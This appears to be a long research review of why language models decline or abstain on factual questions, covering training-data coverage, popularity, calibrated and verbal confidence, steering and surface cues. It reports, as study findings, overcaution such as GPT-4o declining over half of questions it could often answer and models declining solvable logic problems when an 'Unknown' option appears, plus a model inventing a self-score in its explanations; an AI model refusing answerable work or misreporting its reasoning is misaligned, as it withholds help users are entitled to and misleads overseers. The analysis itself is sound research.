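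The frequency features also include how common the model's answer is, so they measure more than the question's distance from the training text. In one of their decision trees, the researchers found a branch that caught 57 wrong outputs. In the examples they give from it, the model had written only "Q:", copied from the format of the prompt. Detecting such replies is useful, but it is unrelated to how well the training text covers a subject.

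In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never occur in the training text. Even ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him" are missing. An unseen sequence is therefore a poor sign that a model lacks the answer.

### When familiarity leads to wrong answers

Popularity can also make a model's errors harder to spot. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. For basketball players, the median wrong city had articles in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the median correct city.

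Models don't always favor familiar names when they get an answer wrong. ChatGPT got 94% of the film questions right, and on the rest the median wrong director had articles in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the real director. But a model that does favor familiar names could also do worse on multiple-choice tests, because *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones.

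Across the six models, the average confidence in a wrong answer was 0.765. Ni and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer appears in the same Wikipedia articles as the question's subject. For films and songs, ChatGPT tended to be more confident in wrong answers that appeared with the subject more often. The correlations were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after they controlled for the popularity of the subject and the answer, but only 0.04 for basketball players.

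Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided errors into associated and unassociated ones. If a model states that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is associated, because the model is probably relying on a real and strong association between Obama and the city. If it states that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the error is unassociated, and the model may have no information about her at all.

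They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to later parts of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with subjects grouped by page views.

| Result | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
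| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

The model was about ten times as accurate on the most popular subjects as on the least popular. But associated errors made up about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% on the least popular. Page views separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but separated correct answers from associated errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

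The probability the model assigned to its answer had almost the same weakness, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49. Confidence, the main alternative to distance for explaining why models decline to answer, therefore fails on many of the same questions as popularity.

Associated errors were also hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors. Training it on associated errors instead raised the rate for associated errors only to 33%.

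### The fact matters more than the topic

These results are consistent with each other if whether a model knows a fact depends mainly on how well the training text covers that fact. The number of documents that mention a subject and an answer together measures this coverage fairly directly. Popularity measures it less directly, since famous subjects have more of their facts written down. Sentence embeddings and word counts are less direct still, since they mainly capture a question's topic and phrasing.

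Ni and colleagues compared two of these measures on the same questions. They trained a small network to judge whether each of a model's answers was right. When the network used only the model's confidence, its judgments were correct 77.1% of the time. Adding the popularity of the question's subject raised this to only 77.9%. Adding the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer raised it to 82.6%. Unlike the count that Kandpal and colleagues used, this one doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

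They also found that, among facts with similar document counts, models were more accurate when those documents made up a larger share of the text about the subject. Models can therefore be less accurate on a fact about a famous person than on a similarly documented fact about someone obscure, because more of the text about the famous person covers other facts.

We could ask a model which city Barack Obama was born in (Honolulu), where he went to kindergarten (Noelani Elementary School), and which club an obscure footballer played for. The document counts below are invented.

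| Question | Documents that mention the subject | Documents that also mention the answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama's birthplace | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| Obama's kindergarten | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% |
| The footballer's club | 25 | 20 | 80% |

A model is more likely to know the footballer's club than Obama's kindergarten. Each appears in only 20 documents, but nearly everything written about the footballer mentions his club. Measured by popularity, however, the two Obama questions are equally easy and the footballer question is by far the hardest. An embedding would probably also place the kindergarten question close to the training text, because so much has been written about Obama's childhood and education.

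Punahou School is also a plausible wrong answer to the kindergarten question. Obama attended it later, it is in Honolulu too, and far more documents mention it, so a model could easily name it with high confidence. A system that declined questions about obscure subjects would then get the kindergarten question wrong and decline the footballer question, which it might have got right.

Counting documents that mention two names together also has limits, because a document can mention both without stating the fact that connects them. For example, far more documents may mention Obama with Chicago than with Honolulu, but models can still learn that he was born in Honolulu because so many of the documents that mention him with Honolulu state this plainly.

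### Facts that most models lack

A fact can be in the training text and still be missing from the model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. Each model attempted each question eight times, and a fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the attempts were right.

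Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers. Training data usually includes Wikipedia, so many of these facts probably appeared in the models' training data at least once. This fits the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models do badly on facts that only a handful of training documents mention.

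A fact's popularity made little difference to whether the models knew it. Even among the most popular tenth of facts, each model lacked at least 58%. For one version of Google's Gemma 4, the share of facts unknown in Arabic fell only from 91% in the least popular tenth to 82% in the most popular. A classifier that used popularity alone separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60. Popularity may have been a worse predictor here than in the study by Cheang and colleagues because all the facts come from an area that these models cover thinly.

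Models from different developers lacked many of the same facts. For pairs of models, Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts that both models in a pair lacked by the number that at least one of them lacked. The result was between 0.75 and 0.91 for pairs from different families. The same calculation for known facts gave only 0.16 to 0.61.

Much of that contrast would appear even if the models' gaps in knowledge were unrelated. Suppose two models each lack a random 85% of the facts, independently of each other. Both would lack 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the facts and at least one would lack 98%, so the overlap in what they lack would be 0.74. Both would know only 2% of the facts and at least one would know 28%, so the overlap in what they know would be 0.08. The observed overlap was 5 to 12 times as large as chance levels calculated this way for known facts, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as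 large for unknown ones.

We would expect both patterns if the models learned from similar web text that covers some facts well and others barely at all. However, the researchers did not examine the training text, and some questions may be harder than others for any model. They also used facts from a single subject area and did not test the strongest commercial models, which may know more of those facts.

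Researchers without access to training data can still use a second model's failures as a rough measure of how well public text covers a fact, because the gaps in models' knowledge overlap. If one model lacks a fact, a model from another family lacks it too in 76% to 99% of cases. That is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knows nothing.

Models don't always express doubt when they don't know a fact, and how often they do varies with the language of the question. Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when asked in English. The other four models also expressed doubt more often in Arabic, by varying amounts.

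## Do retrieval scores and question embeddings predict abstention?

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the RAG score and question embeddings both predicted GPT-4o's abstentions only weakly, though the embeddings did slightly better. Confidence was a much stronger predictor than either, though probably not by the factor of ten that the paper reports.

### Measuring confidence before offering an abstain option

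The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions that are hard for language models. The researchers made them multiple-choice by having a small language model write three wrong answers to each: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For the question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The researchers used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 to calibrate confidence.

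Each model first answered every question with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer. They measured this first because adding an abstain option changes the probabilities. In a later run, they told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Confidence measured during that run had a correlation of -0.91 with the abstention rate, compared with -0.69 for confidence measured beforehand. The later measurement looked like a better predictor only because it already reflected the decision to abstain.

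The researchers calibrated confidence by dividing the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For GPT-4o the best constant was 4.1. If the model gives one option a raw probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other three, its calibrated confidence is 0.57. If the raw probability is 0.999, the calibrated confidence is 0.70. Calibration spreads out values that were crowded near 1, which affects the results.

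The researchers then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they told the models to be very careful, added that "It's better to be safe than sorry," and warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one.

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. That is a small gain for declining more than half the questions. If GPT-4o had given the same answers as before, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. This figure is approximate because adding the fifth option changed which answer the model ranked highest in 18% of cases.

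### The regression

To find out what predicted these abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several predictors at once:

Pr(abstain) = *σ*(*β*₀ + *β*_C Conf + *β*_D Diff + *β*_R RAG + Σ *β*_i Emb_i), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Conf is calibrated confidence and RAG is the RAG score. Diff is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. The sum runs over the 10 embedding components. *σ* turns any number into a probability, with *σ*(0) = 0.5. Each coefficient *β* gives the direction and strength of one predictor's effect when the others stay fixed.

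The fitted model gives the observed pattern of answers and abstentions some likelihood *L*. Two measures of fit use it:

pseudo-*R*² = 1 - (ln *L* / ln *L*₀)

AIC = 2*k* - 2 ln *L*

*L*₀ is the likelihood under a model that uses only the overall abstention rate, so a pseudo-*R*² of 0 means the predictors don't improve the fit. Pseudo-*R*² values tend to be low even for useful predictors, and they aren't percentages of variance. AIC penalizes a model for its number of fitted coefficients, *k*, because even a useless predictor improves the fit a little by chance. A lower AIC is better.

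The table shows how well each kind of predictor, used alone, predicted when GPT-4o abstained. The last column can be calculated from the pseudo-*R*² values and the abstention rate.

| Predictor alone | Pseudo-*R*² | Approximate improvement in AIC over no predictors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.106 | 143 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 | 24 |
| Ten embedding components | 0.017 | 3 |
| RAG score | 0.005 | 5 |

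The embeddings have a higher pseudo-*R*² than the RAG score but a smaller improvement in AIC, because they use ten coefficients to get there.

This regression leaves out confidence, so the RAG score would also pick up any indirect effect in which poor public coverage of a subject made GPT-4o less confident and low confidence made it abstain. The pseudo-*R*² of 0.005 implies that the total effect is small. Starting from a 50% abstention rate, a RAG score one standard deviation higher would go with an abstention rate about 4 points lower.

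The researchers standardised the predictors in the full regression to make them comparable, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase on the log-odds of abstention. The coefficient was -0.99 for confidence, -0.10 for the RAG score and 0.11 for difficulty. From a 50% abstention rate, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence lowers the rate to *σ*(-0.99) = 27%, a drop of about 23 points, while the same increase in the RAG score lowers it by about 2.5 points.

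These changes are safer to rely on than the paper's absolute figures. The paper reports that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence and attributes this figure to the regression on confidence alone, but that regression's coefficients give 2.746 / 4.871 = 56%.

When the regression included confidence, the RAG score had no statistically significant effect. The effect's 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.25 to 0.05, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with a drop of 6 points per standard deviation.

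### Is confidence ten times as strong?

Adding difficulty, the RAG score and the embeddings to confidence raised the pseudo-*R*² from 0.106 to 0.139 (χ²(12) = 45.0). If the twelve added predictors were useless, χ² would average about 12 and would reach 45 or more only about once in 100,000 tries. At least one of these question features therefore helps predict GPT-4o's abstentions beyond what measured confidence can.

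Most of this improvement seems to come from the embeddings, since neither difficulty nor the RAG score was significant in the full regression. The sixth component was the strongest and also the most closely correlated with difficulty, though the regression already controls for difficulty.

Kumaran and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.106 for this component and conclude that confidence was 9.4 times as strong. Other statistics in the paper suggest a ratio closer to three, an inference that rests on two details.

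The standard errors suggest that the component is on a different scale from the other predictors. Predictors on the same scale in the same regression should have similar standard errors. Those for confidence, difficulty and the RAG score are between 0.075 and 0.094, but the component's is only 0.026. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error gives its z-value, which doesn't depend on the scale. The z-values are 10.56 for confidence and 4.04 for the component, a ratio of 2.6.

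The sixth component's standardised coefficient is identical to its raw coefficient, which suggests that the researchers left the component on its original scale. In their later analysis of instructed thresholds, the tenth component's standardised coefficient is about 2.5 times its raw one. Earlier components vary more than later ones by construction, so standardising the sixth should increase its coefficient at least as much, to 0.26 or higher. From a 50% abstention rate, abstention would then change by 6 or 7 percentage points per standard deviation. That is still much less than the effect of confidence, but too large to ignore.

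Confidence's advantage over the other predictors also depends on calibration. Difficulty, the RAG score and the embeddings together had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.044 for GPT-4o. Adding calibrated confidence raised this to 0.153, but uncalibrated confidence raised it only to 0.063. For Qwen 80B, uncalibrated confidence added nothing.

The likely reason is that raw probabilities are crowded near 1, so the regression treats 0.99 and 0.999 as nearly the same. The gap remained after the researchers standardised both versions, so they ruled out an artefact of scale. However, standardising only shifts and stretches the values evenly, so it can't undo the crowding. Calibrating is reasonable and used no information about abstention, but the RAG score had no comparable adjustment, although about a third of its values are exactly 0.

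Confidence also has an advantage because the model computes it after reading the answer options, while the RAG score and the embeddings use only the question. A question about an obscure award is easier when one of the options is "Golden Gate", and only confidence can reflect this.

An analysis of Gemma's hidden states suggests that this advantage is large. The researchers tried to predict Gemma's confidence from its hidden state at the end of the question, before it had read any options. The predictions were worse than guessing the average confidence every time. If the hidden state at that point predicts later confidence so poorly, even a perfect measure of the question's distance from training data might not predict it much better. The result for distance might be different in a test without answer options.

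### The other models

The supplement reports how well combinations of the signals predict free abstention for all four models. The third column of the table gives the pseudo-*R*² for difficulty, the RAG score and the embeddings together, and the later columns add confidence.

| Model | Abstention rate | Difficulty, RAG score and embeddings | With calibrated confidence | With verbal confidence | With both |
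| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |

The main analysis gives 0.139 instead of 0.153 for GPT-4o with calibrated confidence, so differences of about 0.01 between these figures mean little.

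Calibrated confidence improved the prediction for every model, but its advantage over the other signals varied a lot and was largest for DeepSeek and smallest for Gemma. For Gemma, difficulty alone had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.026, and adding either confidence or the RAG score and embeddings together raised it to 0.084.

Confidence did this with one coefficient, whereas the RAG score and the embeddings needed eleven, so confidence still has a lower AIC for Gemma, by about 20. But the Gemma results alone would not suggest that a question's topic and wording hardly matter.

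In the same comparison, the RAG score and the embeddings added less for the other models. Together they added 0.044 beyond difficulty alone for Qwen, 0.025 for GPT-4o and 0.017 for DeepSeek. Eleven useless predictors would add about 0.01 by chance, so the figure for DeepSeek could easily be noise.

These figures combine the RAG score with the embeddings, so they don't show how much each contributes. GPT-4o's results suggest that most of the predictive power comes from the embeddings, which would fit the surface-cue explanation at least as well as the distance explanation.

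### Instructed thresholds

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold. Otherwise, the models were to abstain by choosing an option that stood for asking an all-knowing adviser. The researchers ran all 1,000 questions at 11 evenly spaced thresholds from 0% to 100%.

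GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased by about 1 percentage point for each 10-point increase in the threshold. Its confidence in the original run, which used no thresholds, still predicted which questions it declined. The standardised coefficients were 1.03 for the threshold and -1.09 for confidence.

The RAG score predicted abstention better here than under free abstention, with a coefficient of -0.22. This fits the distance hypothesis, since GPT-4o declined less often when Wikipedia text matched the question well. If the model declined half the questions for which retrieval failed, the coefficient implies that it would decline about 41% of otherwise similar questions with an average successful retrieval.

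The z-value of -8.5 overstates the certainty of this effect. The analysis treats the 11,000 responses as independent, but each question appears 11 times with the same RAG score. In the worst case, the 11 responses to a question carry no more information than one, and every z-value for a property of the question should be divided by √11, or about 3.3. The z-value for the RAG score would then be -2.6, which is still significant by the usual standard, but the one for the strongest embedding component would fall from -4.5 to -1.4 and no longer be significant. The z-value for confidence would fall from -34 to about -10, close to its value under free abstention.

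The next table compares the RAG score and embeddings with confidence by how much they add to a regression that already includes the threshold and difficulty. The figures are again pseudo-*R*².

| Model | Threshold and difficulty | Adding RAG score and embeddings | Adding confidence instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.242 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.136 |
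| Gemma 3 27B | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.374 |

Gemma is again the exception. Its abstentions depended mostly on the threshold, and the RAG score and embeddings added about as much to the prediction as confidence did. For DeepSeek, confidence predicted abstention much better than the RAG score and embeddings under free abstention, but only slightly better here.

The models also differed in how much weight they gave to confidence relative to the instructed threshold. For GPT-4o, one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold. The figure was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. It would be 1 for a model that followed the instruction exactly and had perfectly calibrated confidence.

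### Changing confidence inside the model

Regression can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the researchers also altered confidence directly. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states as it runs, and chose Gemma because its hidden states are accessible.

To build that list, they ran Gemma with the abstain option available and kept only the questions it answered correctly. For each question, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They then averaged the hidden states for 25 high-margin questions and for 25 low-margin questions, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. Adding the result should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

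They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62, where steering had a prominent effect.

Steering had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. These figures imply that Gemma was right on only about half of the additional questions it answered.

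The experiment is strong evidence that distance isn't needed to explain large changes in abstention. Steering doesn't change the question, so its RAG score, embedding and distance from the training data stay the same, yet the abstention rate moved by almost 60 points. Distance could still be one of the things that normally lowers confidence.

The researchers may have changed more than confidence in the answer. The margin that defined their two groups includes the probability of abstaining, so the steering list may partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. If so, we would expect adding or subtracting it to change how often the model abstains.

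They addressed a related worry with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes by which it could occur. The analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to a decision. Controlling for difficulty raised the first figure to 71%.

This division is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The shift in probability that the researchers measured is the change in the gap between the probability of abstaining and the probabilities of the answers. That shift was almost bound to account for much of the change in abstention, whatever steering did to the model's confidence in its answer.

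In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) avoided part of this problem by deriving a steering direction for the newer Gemma 4 from hidden states recorded before the model saw any prompt about abstaining. The direction was specific to the model's verbal confidence, and steering along it also changed how often the model later abstained.

### Verbal confidence and what it adds

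In the original study, Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence by showing each model its earlier answer and asking it to choose among ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's choices barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.75 for calibrated confidence, but they predicted its abstentions nearly as well as calibrated confidence did. For Gemma, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than calibrated confidence did.

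The two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, and each improved the prediction when the other was already in the regression. Calibrated confidence therefore misses part of what makes a model abstain, and the embeddings may capture some of it.

Gemma's hidden states at the last token before the answer, taken from the run with no abstain option, predicted later abstention well even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.77). When they also controlled for difficulty, the RAG score and the embeddings, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. The hidden states therefore held a good deal of information about whether Gemma would abstain that neither confidence nor the distance-like measures captured. The researchers leave open what that information is.

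It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of whether the answer is right. The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect correct answers from the same hidden states. After they controlled for the two kinds of confidence, the classifier's output predicted abstention no better than chance.

Kumaran studied this gap between abstention and accuracy in more detail. Models first answered a question and stated their confidence, with no mention of a later step. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The experiment covered eight models or settings, including GPT-4o, and half of them used step-by-step reasoning.

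Verbal confidence predicted the later decision to abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Calibrated confidence predicted the two about equally well. For the models without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of verbal confidence that overlapped with calibrated confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

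Hidden states recorded just after Gemma 4 answered had an AUROC of about 0.94 for predicting whether it would later abstain, and about 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. A model's tendency to keep an answer can therefore be largely set before it has the option to abstain, and can differ considerably from the evidence that the answer is correct. A signal chosen for predicting abstention may do poorly at identifying wrong answers.

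### How far the results extend

All 1,000 questions in the original study are hard, factual and from one dataset. If they are all at a similar distance from the training data, distance has little chance of predicting abstention. It would have a better chance in a test that mixed questions about famous people, obscure people and people who don't exist, and the embeddings and RAG score might also predict better there.

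The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and told models to choose the fifth option if none was clearly correct. Some abstentions may therefore mean "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know".

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, show that adding an abstain option can by itself substantially change how models answer. They asked three models to judge whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. When they removed the third option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

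The same change made little difference on ordinary four-option questions, the format that Kumaran and colleagues used. Models chose "Unknown" on at most 7.4% of them, even on a logical reasoning test where one model got only about half the questions right. The cautious prompt is therefore probably a major reason for the much higher abstention rates in the SimpleQA experiment, though the models and questions also differ.

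Kumaran repeated part of the follow-up without the cautionary wording. The models abstained less often, but verbal confidence still predicted abstention better than it predicted correct answers. The main findings about confidence therefore seem to hold under a different prompt. The follow-up is about kinds of confidence, so it does not show whether the small effects of the RAG score and the embeddings would also hold.

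The original experiment also gave models little or no room to reason, with GPT-4o limited to three tokens. In the follow-up, probabilities taken from a single answer token were weak predictors of both accuracy and abstention in models that reason step by step, perhaps because these models' uncertainty is spread throughout their reasoning. Calibrated confidence might therefore have a much smaller advantage over embeddings in reasoning models. Verbal confidence still predicted their abstentions.

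It was reasonable to leave out Llama, which rarely abstained, but the results therefore describe only models that decline fairly often under this prompt. None of the results are based on a measure of any model's training data.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a reply. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the original study only in 2026, and the follow-up shares its lead author. The closest related experiment is in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether confidence predicts later abstention when the small model Qwen 2.5 7B compares the contrast of images. That task does not involve facts or retrieval, so the evidence comparing confidence with distance still comes from the SimpleQA experiment.

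## Do models decline because a question looks hard?

In the SimpleQA experiment, question embeddings slightly improved predictions of which questions GPT-4o declined, perhaps because the model responds to surface cues. For example, a question about the exact length of a song looks hard to almost anyone.

Surface cues, such as how hard a question looks, help predict when models decline. In one study, they often predicted this as well as confidence did. The wording of the request also has a large effect. In a study of small open models, adding one line to the request raised the average abstention rate by about 70 percentage points.

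### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested the role of surface cues with a game modelled on experiments in which animals can skip trials they are unsure about. A language model first answers a set of questions alone. It then gets the same questions again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the pair to answer as many correctly as possible. The prompt also lists 50 other questions with the model's own ungraded answers, and shows which of those questions the teammate got right. To score well, the model should pass a question to the teammate when the teammate is more likely to get it right.

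The 17 models, including GPT-4o, answered 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA. Ackerman also made a version of GPQA without the options and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with wrong options written by Claude Opus 4.

Ackerman controlled for these surface cues:

- the scientific field and the human-rated difficulty of each GPQA question
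- the topic and answer type of each SimpleQA question
- the question's length
- the percentage of its characters that aren't letters
- the model's guess at what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, for models that reveal their token probabilities.

For the last cue, the model chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to over 80%. Ackerman averaged the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the probability the model gave that range.

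The main statistic is partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing what a third explains. If *C* is confidence, *A* is whether the model answers and *E* is how easy the question looks, then

*r*(*C*, *A* | *E*) = (*r*_CA − *r*_CE *r*_AE) / √[(1 − *r*_CE²)(1 − *r*_AE²)]

Suppose that confidence and answering have a correlation of 0.30, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation between confidence and answering is then (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.07, so how easy the question looks would account for nearly all of the apparent effect of confidence. With several cues, the researcher predicts both confidence and answering from all the cues and correlates the residuals.

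Ackerman first used correctness in the earlier test as a stand-in for confidence. The partial correlation between correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 for every model on every question set, and few models had a significant correlation on all four sets. But correctness is a crude measure of confidence because a lucky guess counts the same as firm knowledge.

The second measure was entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. Its partial correlation with the decision reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. So at least some models rely on something like confidence that these surface cues don't capture.

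Both figures probably understate how much models use their confidence, because that confidence can change between the test and the game. Even on questions they chose to answer in the game, models gave a different answer than they had in the test almost 30% of the time. Some models also rarely passed, even when the teammate had a perfect record. This bias towards answering was common among OpenAI's models, and Ackerman suspects that post-training causes it.

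### Cues that point the wrong way

The combined surface cues often predicted the decision to pass at least as well as correctness or entropy did. But a combined correlation tends to rise as cues are added, even useless ones. Without a correction for this, 16 useless cues would produce a correlation of about 0.18 over 500 questions.

Better evidence that models rely on cues is that the cues sometimes mislead them. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy in the earlier test. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions that asked for a number, even though they did better than average on those. If they had judged their own knowledge accurately, they would have passed less often on these questions.

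If models chose cues at random, about half would point the wrong way, so the cues they respond to carry some information. But passing a question that looks hard to everyone is often a poor choice, because the teammate is also less likely to know the answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices when the prompt allowed it. It passed on a question about the length of a song because the answer needed "precise knowledge that I'm unlikely to have". It also called a question about staff changes at the video game company Naughty Dog highly specific, but chose to answer it, citing its teammate's poor record. In some explanations it made up a score for itself on the earlier questions. These explanations may not reflect what drove the decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with careful use of confidence.

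Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team get more questions right than the better player would have alone. It did so on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to discourage models from relying on surface cues, and the design seems to have helped a little. In a simpler version without a teammate, models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and got nothing for passing. The guess at how many people would know the answer predicted passing better in this version than in the Delegate Game, by 0.07 in AUROC. Entropy predicted passing slightly worse, though that difference could be chance. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, their replies also followed the surface cues more closely than their decisions in the Delegate Game did. Ordinary abstention is more like these simpler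 tasks than like the Delegate Game, so surface cues may matter more in ordinary abstention.

Surface cues can also mislead researchers trying to predict when a model will make something up. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports that the questions in many benchmarks for this task contain strong clues. After these clues were controlled for, information about the model's own state contributed much less to the predictions than earlier work had suggested.

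### Why did confidence do better in the SimpleQA experiment?

Kumaran and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, but concluded that confidence was about ten times as strong as any other predictor. For that figure, they compared confidence with one question feature at a time, while Ackerman combined all the cues.

The formula √(1 − e^(−χ²/*n*)) puts their results on roughly the same scale as Ackerman's. Here χ² is the improvement in fit from adding a group of predictors, and *n* is the number of questions. The formula gives about 0.36 for confidence, and about 0.21 for difficulty, the RAG score and the embeddings together. Twelve useless predictors would give about 0.11 by chance. Confidence is still clearly the stronger predictor, but by much less than a factor of ten.

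Much of the remaining difference may come from calibration. Ackerman calculated entropy from uncalibrated probabilities, which cluster near 1, as they did in the SimpleQA experiment. If one of four options has a probability of 0.99 and the other three are equally likely, the entropy is 0.067. At 0.999 it is 0.009, out of a maximum of 1.39. Ackerman noticed a similar problem in models that reason before answering, whose entropy was too low to predict much. With uncalibrated confidence, the calculation for GPT-4o in the SimpleQA experiment gives only 0.16, below the 0.21 for the question features, so calibration alone could reverse which predictor looks stronger.

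Ackerman's cues were also richer than ten embedding components, which may miss a distinction such as whether the answer is a number. The difficulty score in the SimpleQA experiment doesn't make up for this, because it measures how often GPT-4o was right, which can differ from how hard a question looks.

However, a model's guess at how many people would know the answer is an ambiguous cue. The guess may be low because the model can't answer the question itself, in which case the guess partly measures the model's confidence. Surface cues would then look like stronger predictors of declining than they are, and controlling for the guess would make confidence look like a weaker one.

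The difference in task is a less likely explanation. Surface cues mattered more in the version without a teammate, which would be surprising if judging a teammate distracted models from their own confidence. Question format doesn't seem to matter much either, since Ackerman found no significant difference between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A direct test would be to repeat the Delegate Game with calibrated confidence.

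### When an extra option makes models decline

Models may also decline because the prompt suggests it. When the "Unknown" option was removed in Ling and colleagues' true-or-false experiment, models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had previously declined.

The researchers use this figure to estimate what share of the declined problems the models could solve. Suppose a model either can solve a problem or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it can solve a share *α* of the declined problems, it will get *α* + (1 − *α*)/2 of them right. Setting this equal to 0.66 gives *α* = 0.32, so the models could solve roughly a third of the problems they declined. The estimate ranged from 5% to 67% across models and datasets.

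Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention in addition to expressing real uncertainty. Their headline numbers make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Under the same assumption about guessing, half of all guesses are wrong, so a model guesses on twice as many problems as it gets wrong. The table compares the share of problems on which the model guesses with the share it declined once "Unknown" was available. FLD contains synthetic logic problems, and FOLIO contains logic problems written by people.

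| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Implied share of guesses | Share declined with "Unknown" |
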